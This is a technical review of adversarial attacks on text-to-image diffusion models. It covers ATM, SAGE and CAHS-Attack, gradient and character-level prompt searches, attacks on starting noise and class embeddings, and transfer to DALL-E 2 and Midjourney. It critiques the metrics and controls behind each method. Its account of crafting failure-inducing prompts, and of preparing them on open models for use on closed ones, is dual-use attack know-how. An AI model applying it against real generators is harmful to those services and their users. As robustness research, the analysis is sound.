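
Here $h_y$ is CLIP's score for the requested class, and the inner maximum is the score of the strongest rival. Minimising the loss lowers the requested class's score and raises the rival's until the rival leads by $\kappa$, which Du and colleagues set to 30. That is a very large lead, since CLIP's similarity scores in their plots lie roughly between 12 and 30. If the loss uses the same scale, an image that scores 20 for the requested class and 27 for a rival is already misclassified but still has a loss of 23, so the search keeps moving the image away from the requested class long after the classification has changed. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's targets therefore include low-quality images.

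The fluency and BERTScore penalties keep the wording close to the original. The BERTScore term gives rare words more weight than common ones.

### What the gradient adds to random edits

Du and colleagues tested two sets of 1,000 prompts, each with one prompt per ImageNet class. The short prompts consist of "A photo of" and the class name. ChatGPT wrote the long prompts, which describe the object in up to 77 tokens, and people checked that they contained the class name. As a control, Du and colleagues replaced the search with random edits.

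| | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images that CLIP misclassifies | 18.0% | 21.2% |
| Success of random edits | 79.2% | 41.4% |
| Success of ATM | 91.1% | 81.2% |
| Text similarity after random edits | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Text similarity after ATM | 0.72 | 0.84 |

On short prompts, the gradient adds only 12 percentage points. Du and colleagues explain that a short prompt has few tokens, so any disturbance affects it strongly. Many of their short attacks append a second object, as in "a photo of an ant and a buzzard", and Stable Diffusion often omits one of two objects without any attack. ATM also judges each picture by CLIP's top answer alone, so it records a success when the picture shows both animals but CLIP ranks the buzzard higher, even though the generator drew what the prompt requested.

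On long prompts, using the gradient raised the success rate by 40 points, but the random edits changed the wording less. Cutting the search from 100 steps to 50 gives a fairer comparison. ATM then succeeded on 68.7% of the long prompts with a text similarity of 0.97, so it stayed closer to the clean prompts than the random edits did and still succeeded far more often. This is good evidence that the gradient finds words that matter.

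Extending the search to 150 steps lowered the success rate to 67.2%, which Du and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The distribution may also have narrowed until the 100 candidates were nearly alike. The reported 81.2% is the best result from three settings tried on long prompts, so it may be slightly optimistic. With a different sampler, DPM-Solver, the rate was 76.5%.

How Du and colleagues count a success matters just as much. They divide the number of successful attacks by 1,000 classes, but each class has 100 candidate prompts, and they do not state whether one misclassified image is enough. If it is, and every candidate has the same independent chance $p$, the success rate for a class is

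$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

A rate of 81.2% then requires a $p$ of only 1.7%. CLIP misclassifies 21.2% of the images from clean long prompts, so with fresh noise for every candidate, even unchanged prompts could pass such a test for many classes. The 41.4% rate for random edits is low for such a lenient rule. Fixed noise, a stricter rule or fewer random candidates could each explain it. The experiment lacks a control in which the clean prompt is tried 100 times and the results are counted in the same way.

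Du and colleagues also used a vote of three classifiers, in which an attack failed if any of them still recognised the requested class. The success rates were 91.1% on short prompts and 81.8% on long ones. A stricter test cannot raise the success rate on the same images, so the 81.8% figure is probably a misprint or comes from a different set of images. On clean prompts, at least one of the three classifiers recognised the object in 92.3% of the short cases and 90.4% of the long ones. The vote makes an error by a single classifier a less likely explanation for the results, but it doesn't solve the problem of pictures with two objects, and no person rated the images.

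Without its two wording constraints, ATM had a higher success rate, 91.3% on long prompts. This is weak evidence that the generator is more fragile, because a prompt with a text similarity of 0.37 may no longer be the same request. Most of the drop in success under the constraints comes from the fluency term, which gave a rate of 81.7% when used alone, compared with 89.8% for the BERTScore term alone. Even with both constraints, one attack changed "a cornet musical instrument" to "a cornet keyboard". ATM keeps text similarity high to preserve the request, whereas encoder-only attacks lower it to break the request.

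### Four patterns in the failures

Du and colleagues proposed four patterns based on the failures that ATM found. Their preprint presents all four in the main text, while the conference version moves one of them, word position, to the supplement. Neither version says how many attacks each pattern explains.

**Generation speed.** In a long description of a mountain, ATM replaced "peak" with "peafowl", and the mountain disappeared from the picture. Du and colleagues then encoded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately and joined the vectors, but the picture still showed almost nothing of the mountain. Since neither prompt could alter the other's encoding, the conflict must have arisen after the encoder.

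They suspected that the peafowl wins because it takes shape earlier. To measure speed, they compared the image at each step, $x_t$, with the finished image, $x_0$, using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images:

$$v(t) \approx \text{SSIM}(x_t,x_0)-\text{SSIM}(x_{t+1},x_0)$$

Across 1,000 images of various classes, all generated from the same starting noise, some approached their final form much sooner than others. A second image measure, LPIPS, gave the same result. These measurements support the claim that images develop at different speeds, but the claim that the faster object takes over the outline and the slower one vanishes is inferred from examples. SSIM also covers the background, so a plain backdrop could make an image appear to develop quickly whatever object it contains. A proper test would measure both speeds for many pairs of nouns and check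 whether they predict which noun survives.

**Shared outlines.** The prompt "A photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. Du and colleagues tested whether the objects' shared outline explained this by switching prompts during generation. They began with the salmon alone and changed the prompt to the feather after about eight of 50 steps. The result closely resembled the fused picture from the joint prompt. When they switched to a magician instead, no magician appeared.

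This experiment is the paper's most direct evidence for a fault in denoising, because it sets the outline with one prompt and fills it in with another. The supplement repeats the switch in both directions for four more pairs, including a weasel with an elephant. However, these pairs were already known to fuse, and the magician is the only counterexample described in detail. Du and colleagues propose that fusion occurs when the early outlines differ by less than some threshold, but they give no value for it and do not test the rule on new pairs.

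**Double meanings.** "A photo of a bat" produces the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produces sports equipment. A heat map that traces parts of the image to words linked "bat" to the stick-like object. Du and colleagues generated 100 images each for "bat", "baseball bat" and "bat and a ball" and compared their CLIP vectors. The vectors for "bat and a ball" spread across the regions of both meanings.

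The measurements support the change of meaning, but it is hard to call the result a fault, since most readers would also take "a bat and a ball" to mean sports equipment. The prompt "a photo of a warthog and a traitor" is a stranger case. It produced something like a military vehicle or aircraft. "Warthog" is the nickname of an American attack aircraft, but a reader would probably still expect the animal.

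**Word position.** A long prompt about clogs begins "A type of footwear" and later mentions Dutch culture. Replacing "footwear" with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch" with "pistol" still produced clogs. The two words differ in more than position, since "footwear" states what the object is. Du and colleagues therefore tried "A photo of A, B and C" with a cat, a pistol and clogs in all six orders. They show the pictures but give no rates over many seeds. They say that the earlier replacement matters for some nouns and the later one for others. Any outcome would fit this claim, so it does not predict where an attack should change a prompt.

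### SAGE: searching noise, vectors and readable prompts

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presented SAGE, which searches for prompts that people can understand and checks each picture against the new prompt. This avoids the question of whether a changed prompt still makes the original request. SAGE also searches the starting noise and the vectors that represent the text.

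For the **starting noise**, the prompt stays at, say, "A photo of a cat", and SAGE adds a perturbation $d_z$ to the noise. The gradient would normally have to pass back through every denoising step, where it tends to vanish. Liu and colleagues create a shortcut by also mixing the perturbation into a later latent:

$$z_t^{*} = 0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,d_z$$

They do this 20 steps before the end, so the gradient reaches $d_z$ without passing through the earlier steps. They remove the shortcut before generating the final image. The shortcut changed the classifier's top prediction in 0.02% of the 256,000 image pairs checked.

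For the **text vectors**, SAGE appends one vector to the representation of "A photo of a cat" and adjusts that vector for up to 250 steps. The vector need not match any word. In the published formulas, SAGE appends it to the encoder's output, so the encoder never processes it.

For **readable prompts**, the language model LLaMA proposes at least 100 possible next words. SAGE optimises free vectors for the next two positions, with a term that keeps the first vector near one of the proposals, and then appends the proposed word closest to that vector. Optimising the second position as well lets SAGE choose a word that is harmless by itself but makes the following word more damaging. SAGE repeats this for up to ten words.

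### Checking that the picture is really wrong

SAGE's loss adds up the probabilities that several image models assign to the requested object. These models include ordinary and hardened classifiers and an object detector, but at first they were still easy to fool with changes in style or texture. Liu and colleagues therefore trained another classifier on images reduced to their edges, which forces it to rely on shape. In 40 searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding this classifier raised the share of failures that people confirmed from 32.5% to 77.5%.

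Without it, about two-thirds of the apparent failures were errors by the image models, so the search had mostly found accidental output attacks. That figure does not apply directly to ATM, which changes words and has less freedom to create misleading textures. But it shows that a success rate means little when the same kind of classifier guides the search and judges the result.

Seven students from three institutions checked SAGE's results. Three of them rated each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt, and an image counted as correct if its average rating was at least 3. For 76.2% of the images, all three ratings agreed or one differed by a single point (a variance of at most 0.222). The raters also judged whether the prompts were natural and intelligible.

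Liu and colleagues tested each free vector or prompt by generating 100 images from random noise. They counted a free vector as successful if more than 80 of the images were failures, and a prompt if more than 10 were. They chose the lower threshold for prompts because the classifiers can't detect mistakes such as a wrong action or viewpoint, and because prompts that sometimes produce images without the object often cause other faults too.

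The table gives success rates after human checks. Each experiment consisted of 512 searches over 20 common object categories. DeepFloyd is a generator with a T5 text encoder, and GLIDE is an earlier diffusion model.

| Generator and method | Starting noise | Free vector | Readable prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, baseline | 12.5% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE | 80.7% | 87.5% | 59.8% |
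| DeepFloyd, baseline | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| DeepFloyd, SAGE | 74.6% | 84.2% | 52.1% |
| GLIDE, SAGE | 88.9% | 88.0% | 70.7% |

The baselines are ordinary projected gradient descent for the noise, random vectors for the free vector, and a greedy search through LLaMA's proposals for the prompts. The greedy search used the score of one classifier, while SAGE used a group of them, so the gap in the last column reflects SAGE's better scoring as well as its use of the gradient.

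A 10% threshold is low for an unstable generator. For five fragile categories, such as umbrellas and unicycles, the plainest prompt with random noise gave irrelevant images 2.7% of the time with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% with version 1.5 and 50.5% with GLIDE. An unchanged prompt for one of these objects could pass the test on GLIDE. Most successful prompts seem to be well above the threshold, however. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people judged an average of 67.5% of the images from these prompts to be failures.

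Some of these prompts are ordinary. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually works on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but with "fighting" in place of "and", 97% of the images had no cat. The model apparently treated "fighting fish" as the name of a fish. Stable Diffusion 1.5, GLIDE and DeepFloyd did not make this mistake. The prompt for a cat "chasing" dogs failed in 66% of images, compared with 29% for a cat "playing with" dogs. A developer can learn more from a prompt that a user might type than from a nonsense suffix.

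### Locating the fault

The noise search is the clearest evidence that some faults arise in denoising. With the same prompt and vectors, most starting noise gives an acceptable cat, but some gives a distorted image or a natural-looking background with no cat. Liu and colleagues found connected regions of noise around the distorted cases that produced similar distortions even with other prompts.

It is less clear how often users would encounter such regions. The perturbation can move each number in the noise by up to 1, a full standard deviation. Statistical tests flagged 12.7% of SAGE's noise samples as unlikely to be ordinary random noise, compared with 75.0% for the baseline. These tests check the overall distribution of the numbers but not their arrangement, so a sample could pass despite a spatial pattern that would almost never occur by chance. The failure rates under random sampling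 are a better guide to ordinary use.

The free-vector experiment shows that an unusual input can steer the generator, but it is weaker evidence of how the generator handles real text. In one example, a vector appended to "A photo of a cat" always produced a car. The similarity between the new text vectors and the clean prompt was 0.742, compared with 0.546 for "A photo of a car". Liu and colleagues infer that the attack targets the diffusion process itself. The failure does come from how the generator uses the vector, since the vector bypasses the encoder, but perhaps no typed prompt could produce such a vector.

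Liu and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP encoder, with DeepFloyd to separate the encoder's faults from the generator's for readable prompts. The figures are the average percentages of images that people judged to be failures.

| What the prompt tests | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|
| Specific actions, such as chasing | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Which noun a verb belongs to | 90.4% | 26.5% |
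| Which noun an adjective belongs to | 91.5% | 31.4% |
| Keeping subject and object separate | 78.9% | 42.6% |
| Words with very strong associations | 73.3% | 38.6% |

Stable Diffusion, for example, treats "a cat drawing a flower" as a request for a drawing of a cat and a flower. DeepFloyd makes far fewer such mistakes, which suggests that CLIP's encoder causes many of Stable Diffusion's. The gap between the two models is smaller for specific actions. Stable Diffusion tends to produce an attractive picture without the requested object, whereas 33.2% of DeepFloyd's images contained all the objects but in a strange or distorted form. Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepFloyd's encoder encoded some of these actions correctly but that denoising failed to depict them. They draw a similar conclusion for body parts and viewpoints.

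The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the text encoder, because Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd also differ in their image generators and training. If the prompts came from searches on Stable Diffusion, as the published examples did, the comparison also favours DeepFloyd, because the search selected prompts that fail on Stable Diffusion. Training the same generator with each encoder would be a better test.

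*CAHS-Attack* (2025) instead argues that Stable Diffusion's vulnerability stems fundamentally from its CLIP text encoder. Its method builds suffixes with a tree search guided by CLIP, so it is well suited to finding faults in the encoder but not those that arise later. The two explanations are compatible. Experiments with separately encoded prompts, prompt switching and fixed prompts with different noise all show faults after the encoder, while the gap between Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd suggests that the encoder accounts for a large share of the misread sentences.

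### Newer and faster generators

ATM and SAGE date from 2023, and newer generators change both the computing resources an image loss needs and the faults it could find. *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a study of recovering prompts from images, describes SDXL Turbo, which needs only one to four denoising steps. The exact gradient then passes through at most four steps instead of 50, which removes most of the memory problem and much of the risk that the gradient vanishes. A single-step model also produces no early outline for a later prompt to fill in. If shared outlines cause objects to fuse, as Du and colleagues suggest, one-step models should fuse them differently. Running ATM on such a model would test this explanation.

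The search is harder when a generator uses different kinds of text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, combines two CLIP encoders with a T5 encoder, according to *PROMPTMINER*. An image loss helps here because its gradient accounts for how much the generator relies on each encoder. But CLIP and T5 divide text into different tokens, so a distribution over CLIP's vocabulary, like the one in ATM, is not a valid input for T5. The attacker would have to search over whole words or text strings that every encoder can process.

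Computing time remains an obstacle on large models. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that a gradient search for a single prompt can take more than 20 minutes on FLUX. At 20 minutes per prompt, repeating ATM's test on 1,000 classes with one prompt per class would take about two weeks of continuous computing. The paper also reports that T5's sentence-level representations limit how well attacks developed for Stable Diffusion carry over.

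## Class labels and their learned vectors

Changing the number that stands for "otter" selects a different class, so a gradient-guided attack can only adjust the class embedding $E_k$ or a weighted mixture of several labels.

Either route requires more access than an attack on a prompt. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. They must then either change the model's parameters by overwriting $E_k$, a row of the embedding table, or use software that accepts a vector or a set of weights in place of a class number.

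The requirement that the apparent request stay the same also constrains the attacker much less, because the interface shows "otter" whatever happens to the vector behind it. Even copying the whole volcano vector into the otter row would meet the requirement. A reader can recognize a changed prompt as a different request and reject it, but can't judge a changed embedding by reading it. The limit on the size of the change therefore has to distinguish an attack from simply substituting one class's vector for another's.

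### The search for a small change

Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that an image classifier gives to class $k$ for image $x$. An untargeted attack looks for a change $\delta$ of length at most $\rho$ that makes the requested class as unlikely as possible, on average over the starting noise $z$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[-\log p_k\big(G(z,E_k+\delta)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_2\le\rho$$

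Each step moves $\delta$ a distance $\eta$ along the gradient and shortens the result if it exceeds the limit:

$$g=\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L},\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi_\rho\!\left(\delta+\eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right),\qquad \Pi_\rho(u)=u\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\rho}{\|u\|_2}\right)$$

A targeted attack raises $\log p_j$ for another class $j$ instead. The search is simpler than one over words because any vector is a valid input, so the attacker doesn't have to map it back to a real token. In a diffusion model, the gradient still has to pass back through the denoising steps.

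For a mixture, the attacker replaces $E_k$ with $\sum_j w_jE_j$, where the weights $w_j$ are nonnegative and sum to one. Moving a small weight $\alpha$ from class $k$ to class $j$ changes the loss by about $\alpha\,g\cdot(E_j-E_k)$. HotFlip uses the same estimate for tokens, and in both cases one backward pass is enough to rank every alternative. The estimate should be more accurate for mixtures, because $\alpha$ can be tiny, whereas a token has to change completely. A mixture is also easier to interpret than a free vector. However, a label that is 90% otter and 10% volcano partly specifies a volcano, so above some weight, a volcano behind the otter no longer counts as an error by the model.

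### The closest experiments

No published attack appears to change a class embedding within a set limit to make a GAN or a diffusion model draw the wrong content. Related studies provide only indirect evidence, because they either attack a different input or search the embedding for another purpose. For example, Liu and colleagues attacked StyleGAN-XL, a class-conditional GAN, by changing only the starting noise, and people confirmed failures in 85.0% of the searches. *DeContext as Defense* (2025) attacks the conditioning of diffusion transformers through the images supplied as context.

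The nearest experiment tried to repair a model's poor images. Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, froze the ImageNet model BigGAN and used gradients to adjust only its class embedding, a vector of 128 numbers. Over 200 steps, they maximised a classifier's probability for a chosen class on images generated from batches of random noise. BigGAN had produced unrecognisable patterns for "window screen", but with a new embedding it produced varied, recognisable window screens.

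They then searched for embeddings that produce scenes from Places365, a collection of place photographs that BigGAN had not been trained on. In one version, they started each search from the embeddings of the five ImageNet classes whose images were closest to the scene. For "hotel room", the closest class was "quilt", which mostly produced beds with blankets, while the new embeddings produced bedrooms with lamps and windows. Over 50 scene classes, a Places365 classifier recognised the requested scene in 49% of the images, compared with 17% for the closest ImageNet class and 57% for real photographs. The same kind of classifier guided the search, which inflates the 49% figure, but FID also improved from 53.2 to 42.3.

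This is good evidence that gradient-based changes to the class embedding alone can change a frozen generator's output. It provides little evidence about the effect of small changes to the embedding, because the only limit was that each number in the vector had to stay between −0.59 and 0.61.

Li and colleagues also added random noise to the embeddings of 50 ImageNet classes with little variety in their images:

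| Change to the embedding | Images recognised as the class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 24.3 |
| Noise of scale 0.1 per number | 82% | 28.8 |
| Noise of scale 0.3 per number | 36% | 84.6 |
| Gradient search that starts near the original, average | 74% | 38.4 |

BigGAN tolerated the smaller noise well. The larger noise damaged the images without turning them into another class. Daisies, for instance, became unrecognisable. The search in the last row was meant to make the images easier for one classifier, AlexNet, to recognise, but a second classifier recognised them less often than before. When 52 people compared images from hand-picked new embeddings with the originals, they rated the two about equally realistic. A drop in one classifier's accuracy after an attack on an embedding would therefore not prove that the content had changed.

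Two other methods apply a gradient to the vector of a class word in Stable Diffusion. *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat" and adjusts only the vector for "cat" before it enters the text encoder. This is an output attack, so the picture must still show a cat. Of 200 searches over ten classes, each with 20 gradient steps, 43.5% succeeded in fooling a classifier. The success rate was 20% when the search changed the text encoder's output instead, and 10% when it changed the starting noise. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (Haque, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a misclassification rate of 79% for a version that carries part of each step over into the next.

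In Lin and colleagues' searches on broccoli, 24 of 400 images (6%) did not look like normal broccoli, compared with 8 of 100 images from the unchanged vector. This suggests that a gradient-guided change to the class vector can mislead a classifier without making the generator less reliable. However, unlike an attack on the content, their search was not designed to remove the broccoli.

### Nearly parallel vectors

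Measurements by Pham and colleagues are the main reason to suspect that class embeddings are fragile. They used the public weights of six diffusion transformers to compute the full condition vector (class embedding plus denoising-step vector, 1,152 numbers) for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of classes and, in an appendix, repeated the calculation with the class embedding alone. The distances in the table are calculated from the average cosines $c$ as $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, which assumes vectors of equal length.

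| Model | Cosine, class plus step | Distance as share of length | Cosine, class alone | Distance as share of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0.900 | 45% | 0.777 | 67% |
| SiT | 0.985 | 17% | 0.544 | 96% |
| MDT | 0.991 | 14% | 0.854 | 54% |
| LightningDiT | 0.978 | 21% | 0.717 | 75% |
| Model-Guidance | 0.993 | 11% | 0.685 | 79% |
| REPA | 0.995 | 10% | 0.519 | 98% |

A simplified case shows how vectors for different classes can be almost parallel and still distinct. Suppose that every condition vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and a class part of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Two such vectors have a dot product of 100 and a squared length of 101 each, so

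$$\cos(v_1,v_2)=\frac{100}{101}\approx 0.99,\qquad \|v_1-v_2\|=\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$$

The vectors are $\sqrt{101}\approx 10.05$ long, so the distance between the classes is about 14% of a vector's length. A change of that size, in the right direction, replaces one class with another, which suggests that the model is sensitive to small changes in these vectors. If the picture changes gradually along the way, it may stop showing the requested class at around half that distance.

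Much of what the class embeddings share comes from the denoising step, so their similarity does not prove that the classes themselves are close together. Adding the same step vector to two class embeddings makes both longer but leaves the distance between them unchanged. REPA's classes therefore seem close together when the step is included (the distance is 10% of the embedding length) and far apart when it is not (98%). The effect is even clearer in U-ViT, another transformer that Pham and colleagues measured. Its class embeddings are almost exactly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.002, but adding the step vectors raises the average to 0.979.

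The cosine between two class embeddings is a poor guide to how the generator behaves. Adding the same vector $a$ to every row of the embedding table and subtracting $a$ from every step vector can change the cosines, but each sum of a class embedding and a step vector stays the same, and so does every picture. The distances between classes also stay the same, so the distance to the nearest other class is a better unit for an attack's budget than a percentage of the embedding's length.

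The generator's response to that distance depends on its later layers. Pham and colleagues write the layer that computes the scale as $\gamma(v)=Wv$, so the scales for two classes differ by $W(v_1-v_2)$, and anything the two vectors share cancels. A small difference can have a large effect if $W$ strongly amplifies it and can be harmless otherwise, and the cosine doesn't measure this amplification.

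The dimensions of the vector are also far from equally important. Pham and colleagues set selected numbers in REPA's condition vector to zero at every denoising step and generated 5,000 images for each setting:

| Numbers set to zero | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.17 | 176.0 |
| 448 smallest (39%) | 7.21 | 172.0 |
| 762 smallest (66%) | 9.22 | 125.2 |
| 1,110 smallest (96%) | 56.2 | 20.5 |
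| 2 largest | 7.85 | 164.2 |
| 8 largest | 523.8 | 1.95 |

They conclude that removing two-thirds of the dimensions leaves quality largely intact. That somewhat overstates the result, since the Inception Score fell by 29%, but removing 39% of the dimensions had very little effect. By contrast, removing the eight largest numbers destroyed the images.

The last row may reflect a loss of information about the image's noise level as well as its class, because the researchers pruned the sum of the class and step embeddings, so it does not prove that a class depends on eight numbers. Their participation ratio, which measures how many numbers carry most of a vector's magnitude, supports this reading. For the six models, it is between 1.5% and 10.5% of the dimensions for the sum, but between 36% and 70% for the class embedding alone, so the few very large numbers seem to come mostly from the step.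 The same positions also vary the most between classes, so zeroing them removes both kinds of information. Replacing each of the eight numbers with its average over all classes would separate the two effects, because it would erase the differences between classes and keep what they share.

A direct test of sensitivity would move $E_k$ in a straight line towards the nearest other class, with the noise fixed, and record the distance at which people stop seeing class $k$. A gradient search that caused failures at a much shorter distance would show a real weakness. The test would also need random changes of the same length as a control. In 1,152 dimensions, a random change of length 1.41 typically has a component of only $1.41/\sqrt{1152}\approx 0.04$ along any given direction, so a generator can withstand random changes to $E_k$ and still be vulnerable to a change in a chosen direction.

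### Large changes that keep the class

A change to the latent can strongly affect the generator's internal features without changing which object appears in the picture. In *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that change an image's appearance but keep its class. They ran the diffusion process backwards from a real photograph to a partly noisy latent $z_t$ and computed the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that describes how fast the network's internal features change with each number in the latent. A small move $v$ in the latent changes the features by about $Jv$, so the directions with the greatest effect are the leading right singular vectors of $J$, which can be found by singular value decomposition.

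With the label held fixed, moves along these directions changed the surroundings and left the class recognisable. In a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, the angler in the background changed while the fish stayed almost the same. Xu and colleagues then removed the leading directions from the latent:

$$\tilde z_t=(I-V_kV_k^{\top})\,z_t$$

where the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest directions. On 1,000 images from 20 ImageNet classes, the network's features afterwards formed clusters that matched the true classes better. The removed directions thus carried relatively little information about the class.

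These directions are changes to the noisy image, with the class embedding $E_k$ held constant, so the study doesn't show how the generator responds to changes in $E_k$. It does show that any attack that simply maximises the change in internal features may change the background rather than the object. Repeating the calculation with $E_k$ as the input would show whether the most sensitive directions in $E_k$ change the object or only its surroundings.

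### Noise on condition vectors during training

Developers can also perturb condition vectors on purpose during training. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, first randomly mislabeled a share of the ImageNet training images. Mislabeling up to about 7.5% of them improved the quality and variety of the generated images, but larger shares eventually reduced both.

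They then left the labels alone and added fresh random noise $\delta$ to the condition vector of every training example:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,e(c)+\delta\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

In the uniform version, each of the $d$ numbers in $\delta$ lies between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$. The Gaussian version draws them from a normal distribution whose scale also shrinks with $\sqrt d$. FID fell for all four models:

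| Model and condition | No noise | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion, class labels | 9.44 | 7.00 | 6.91 |
| DiT, class labels | 6.76 | 5.51 | 5.92 |
| Latent diffusion, captions | 19.85 | 17.93 | 18.59 |
| Latent consistency model, captions | 23.59 | 22.91 | 23.40 |

Chen and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified model in which each class's data follow a Gaussian distribution. A generator trained on clean labels fits its finite sample too closely, and a little label noise spreads its outputs out again. They prove that small enough noise brings the generated distribution closer to the true one. The guaranteed gain is proportional to $\gamma^2 d/n_k$, where $\gamma$ is the noise level and $n_k$ is the number of training examples in the class, so it shrinks as $n_k$ grows.

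This training might also make a generator less sensitive to changes in $E_k$, because the network learns to produce similar outputs for vectors near each label's vector. But the FID scores measure only image quality under ordinary use, and the training noise is random rather than aligned with the gradient. The uniform noise has a typical length of about 0.58 in any number of dimensions, so in a vector of 1,152 numbers its typical component along the gradient is only 0.017.

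## Tests on other models and other media

A changed class embedding affects only the model that contains it, but anyone can type a changed prompt into another generator. If the prompt causes the same failure there, an attacker could prepare prompts on an open model and use them on a closed one.

### Changed prompts on other generators

Du and colleagues gave a random selection of the prompts that ATM had found on Stable Diffusion to two commercial generators, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. They conclude that the prompts also work as black-box attacks. The main text shows four pictures from each generator, and the supplement shows more, including ten from DALL-E 2. They do not report how many prompts they tried or how many failed, so the pictures show that transfer is possible but not how common it is.

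All eight prompts in the main text join two nouns, as in "a photo of a volleyball and a Nemo". DALL-E 2 might handle such pairs badly even if a search on Stable Diffusion had not selected them, and a control with random pairs of nouns would have tested this. For some of the longer prompts, it is no longer clear what a correct picture would show. One description of clogs, for example, begins "A type of camouflage with a long, rigid beak".

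Shahgir and colleagues found that their suffixes, which replace one object with another, did not transfer from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to version 1.4 or to DALL-E 3, though again they give no counts. They think the text encoders are the likely reason. Version 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP, while version 2.1 uses OpenCLIP, a separately trained model of the same kind. They suspect that the training data make the difference, because the two encoders have very similar architectures. But the encoders also differ in size, and the image generators differ too.

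A shared text encoder could explain both results. If two generators use the same frozen encoder $e$, a suffix changes $e(c)$ to the same $e(c')$ in both, and only their responses to those vectors can differ. If they use different encoders $e_1$ and $e_2$, a search that lowers $\cos(e_1(c),e_1(c'))$ does not directly control $e_2(c')$. A string of word fragments that $e_1$ places close to "horse" may not be close to it under $e_2$. DALL-E 2 was also built around CLIP, which might have helped ATM's prompts transfer, but Midjourney's design is not public.

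A simpler explanation is the choice of words. ATM's penalties favour fluent prompts, and "a bat and a ball" is ambiguous to any model trained on English. A suffix such as "titanic tycoon cottages caleb dojo", which turned a backpack into a cabin, depends more on how one encoder combines unrelated words. Ordinary words don't guarantee transfer either, since SAGE's "fighting fish" prompt failed on Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not on the three other generators tested. Running the same suffixes on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 would help distinguish between these explanations. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 share an encoder, so if transfer depends on the encoder, suffixes made on 1.4 should work on 1.5 and fail on 2.1.

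### Searching without gradients

Attackers often lack access to gradients, so *CAHS-Attack* changes single characters in two stages, guided only by text similarity.

The genetic stage replaces three characters anywhere in the prompt. Genetic algorithms normally also combine parts of two candidates, but this one does not, because that would break up the sentence. Each mutation either puts a new character in a position that has already changed, or restores one position and changes another, so the number of altered characters stays at three. The candidates with the lowest text similarity go on to the next round.

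The other stage appends three characters to the best of these prompts by Monte Carlo tree search. Each prompt is the root of a tree, and each branch adds one character. The search repeats four steps:

1. Starting at the root, follow the branches with the lowest average text similarity so far.
2. At the end of that path, add a character and compute the text similarity.
3. If the suffix is still incomplete, fill it with random characters several times and record the lowest similarity.
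4. Update the average of every branch on the path.

With $N$ visits to a branch and a new similarity $s$, the update is

$$V \leftarrow \frac{(N-1)\,V+s}{N}$$

An ordinary tree search uses random completions only to estimate which branches are promising. *CAHS-Attack* also saves the best completion, since an average could hide a rare but very effective suffix. At the end, it selects the prompt with the lowest similarity from either stage.

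The search can work without gradients partly because there are fewer suffixes to try. Three characters chosen from the 95 printable ASCII characters give 857,375 suffixes, compared with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ for five CLIP tokens. Each check also needs only one run of the encoder.

The comparison used ATM's short and long prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50,000 images per evaluation. The paper treats lower text similarity, a lower CLIP score and a higher FID as signs of a stronger attack, although none of them shows that the prompt still means the same thing.

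| Attack | Text similarity, short | CLIP score, short | FID, short | Text similarity, long | CLIP score, long | FID, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.279 | 18.5 | 1.000 | 0.318 | 18.0 |
| QF-Attack, greedy | 0.721 | 0.276 | 23.9 | 0.818 | 0.313 | 15.8 |
| QF-Attack, genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 | 31.3 | 0.797 | 0.318 | 16.6 |
| QF-Attack, gradient | 0.653 | 0.263 | 29.7 | 0.806 | 0.325 | 15.9 |
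| ATM, gradient | 0.522 | 0.269 | 30.1 | 0.781 | 0.331 | 16.3 |
| CAHS-Attack | 0.185 | 0.149 | 118.9 | 0.328 | 0.253 | 79.3 |

CAHS-Attack leads by a wide margin on every measure, but its rules also allow much more damaging changes. QF-Attack only appends characters, and ATM has to keep the noun that names the object. CAHS-Attack can replace three characters inside that noun, and in "A photo of" plus a class name, no other word says what to draw. Tests of the separate stages on short prompts show how much this matters:

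| Version | Text similarity | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search only | 0.622 | 0.259 | 26.7 |
| Genetic stage only | 0.234 | 0.163 | 65.6 |
| Genetic stage, then "###" | 0.212 | 0.160 | 110.8 |
| Both stages | 0.185 | 0.149 | 118.9 |

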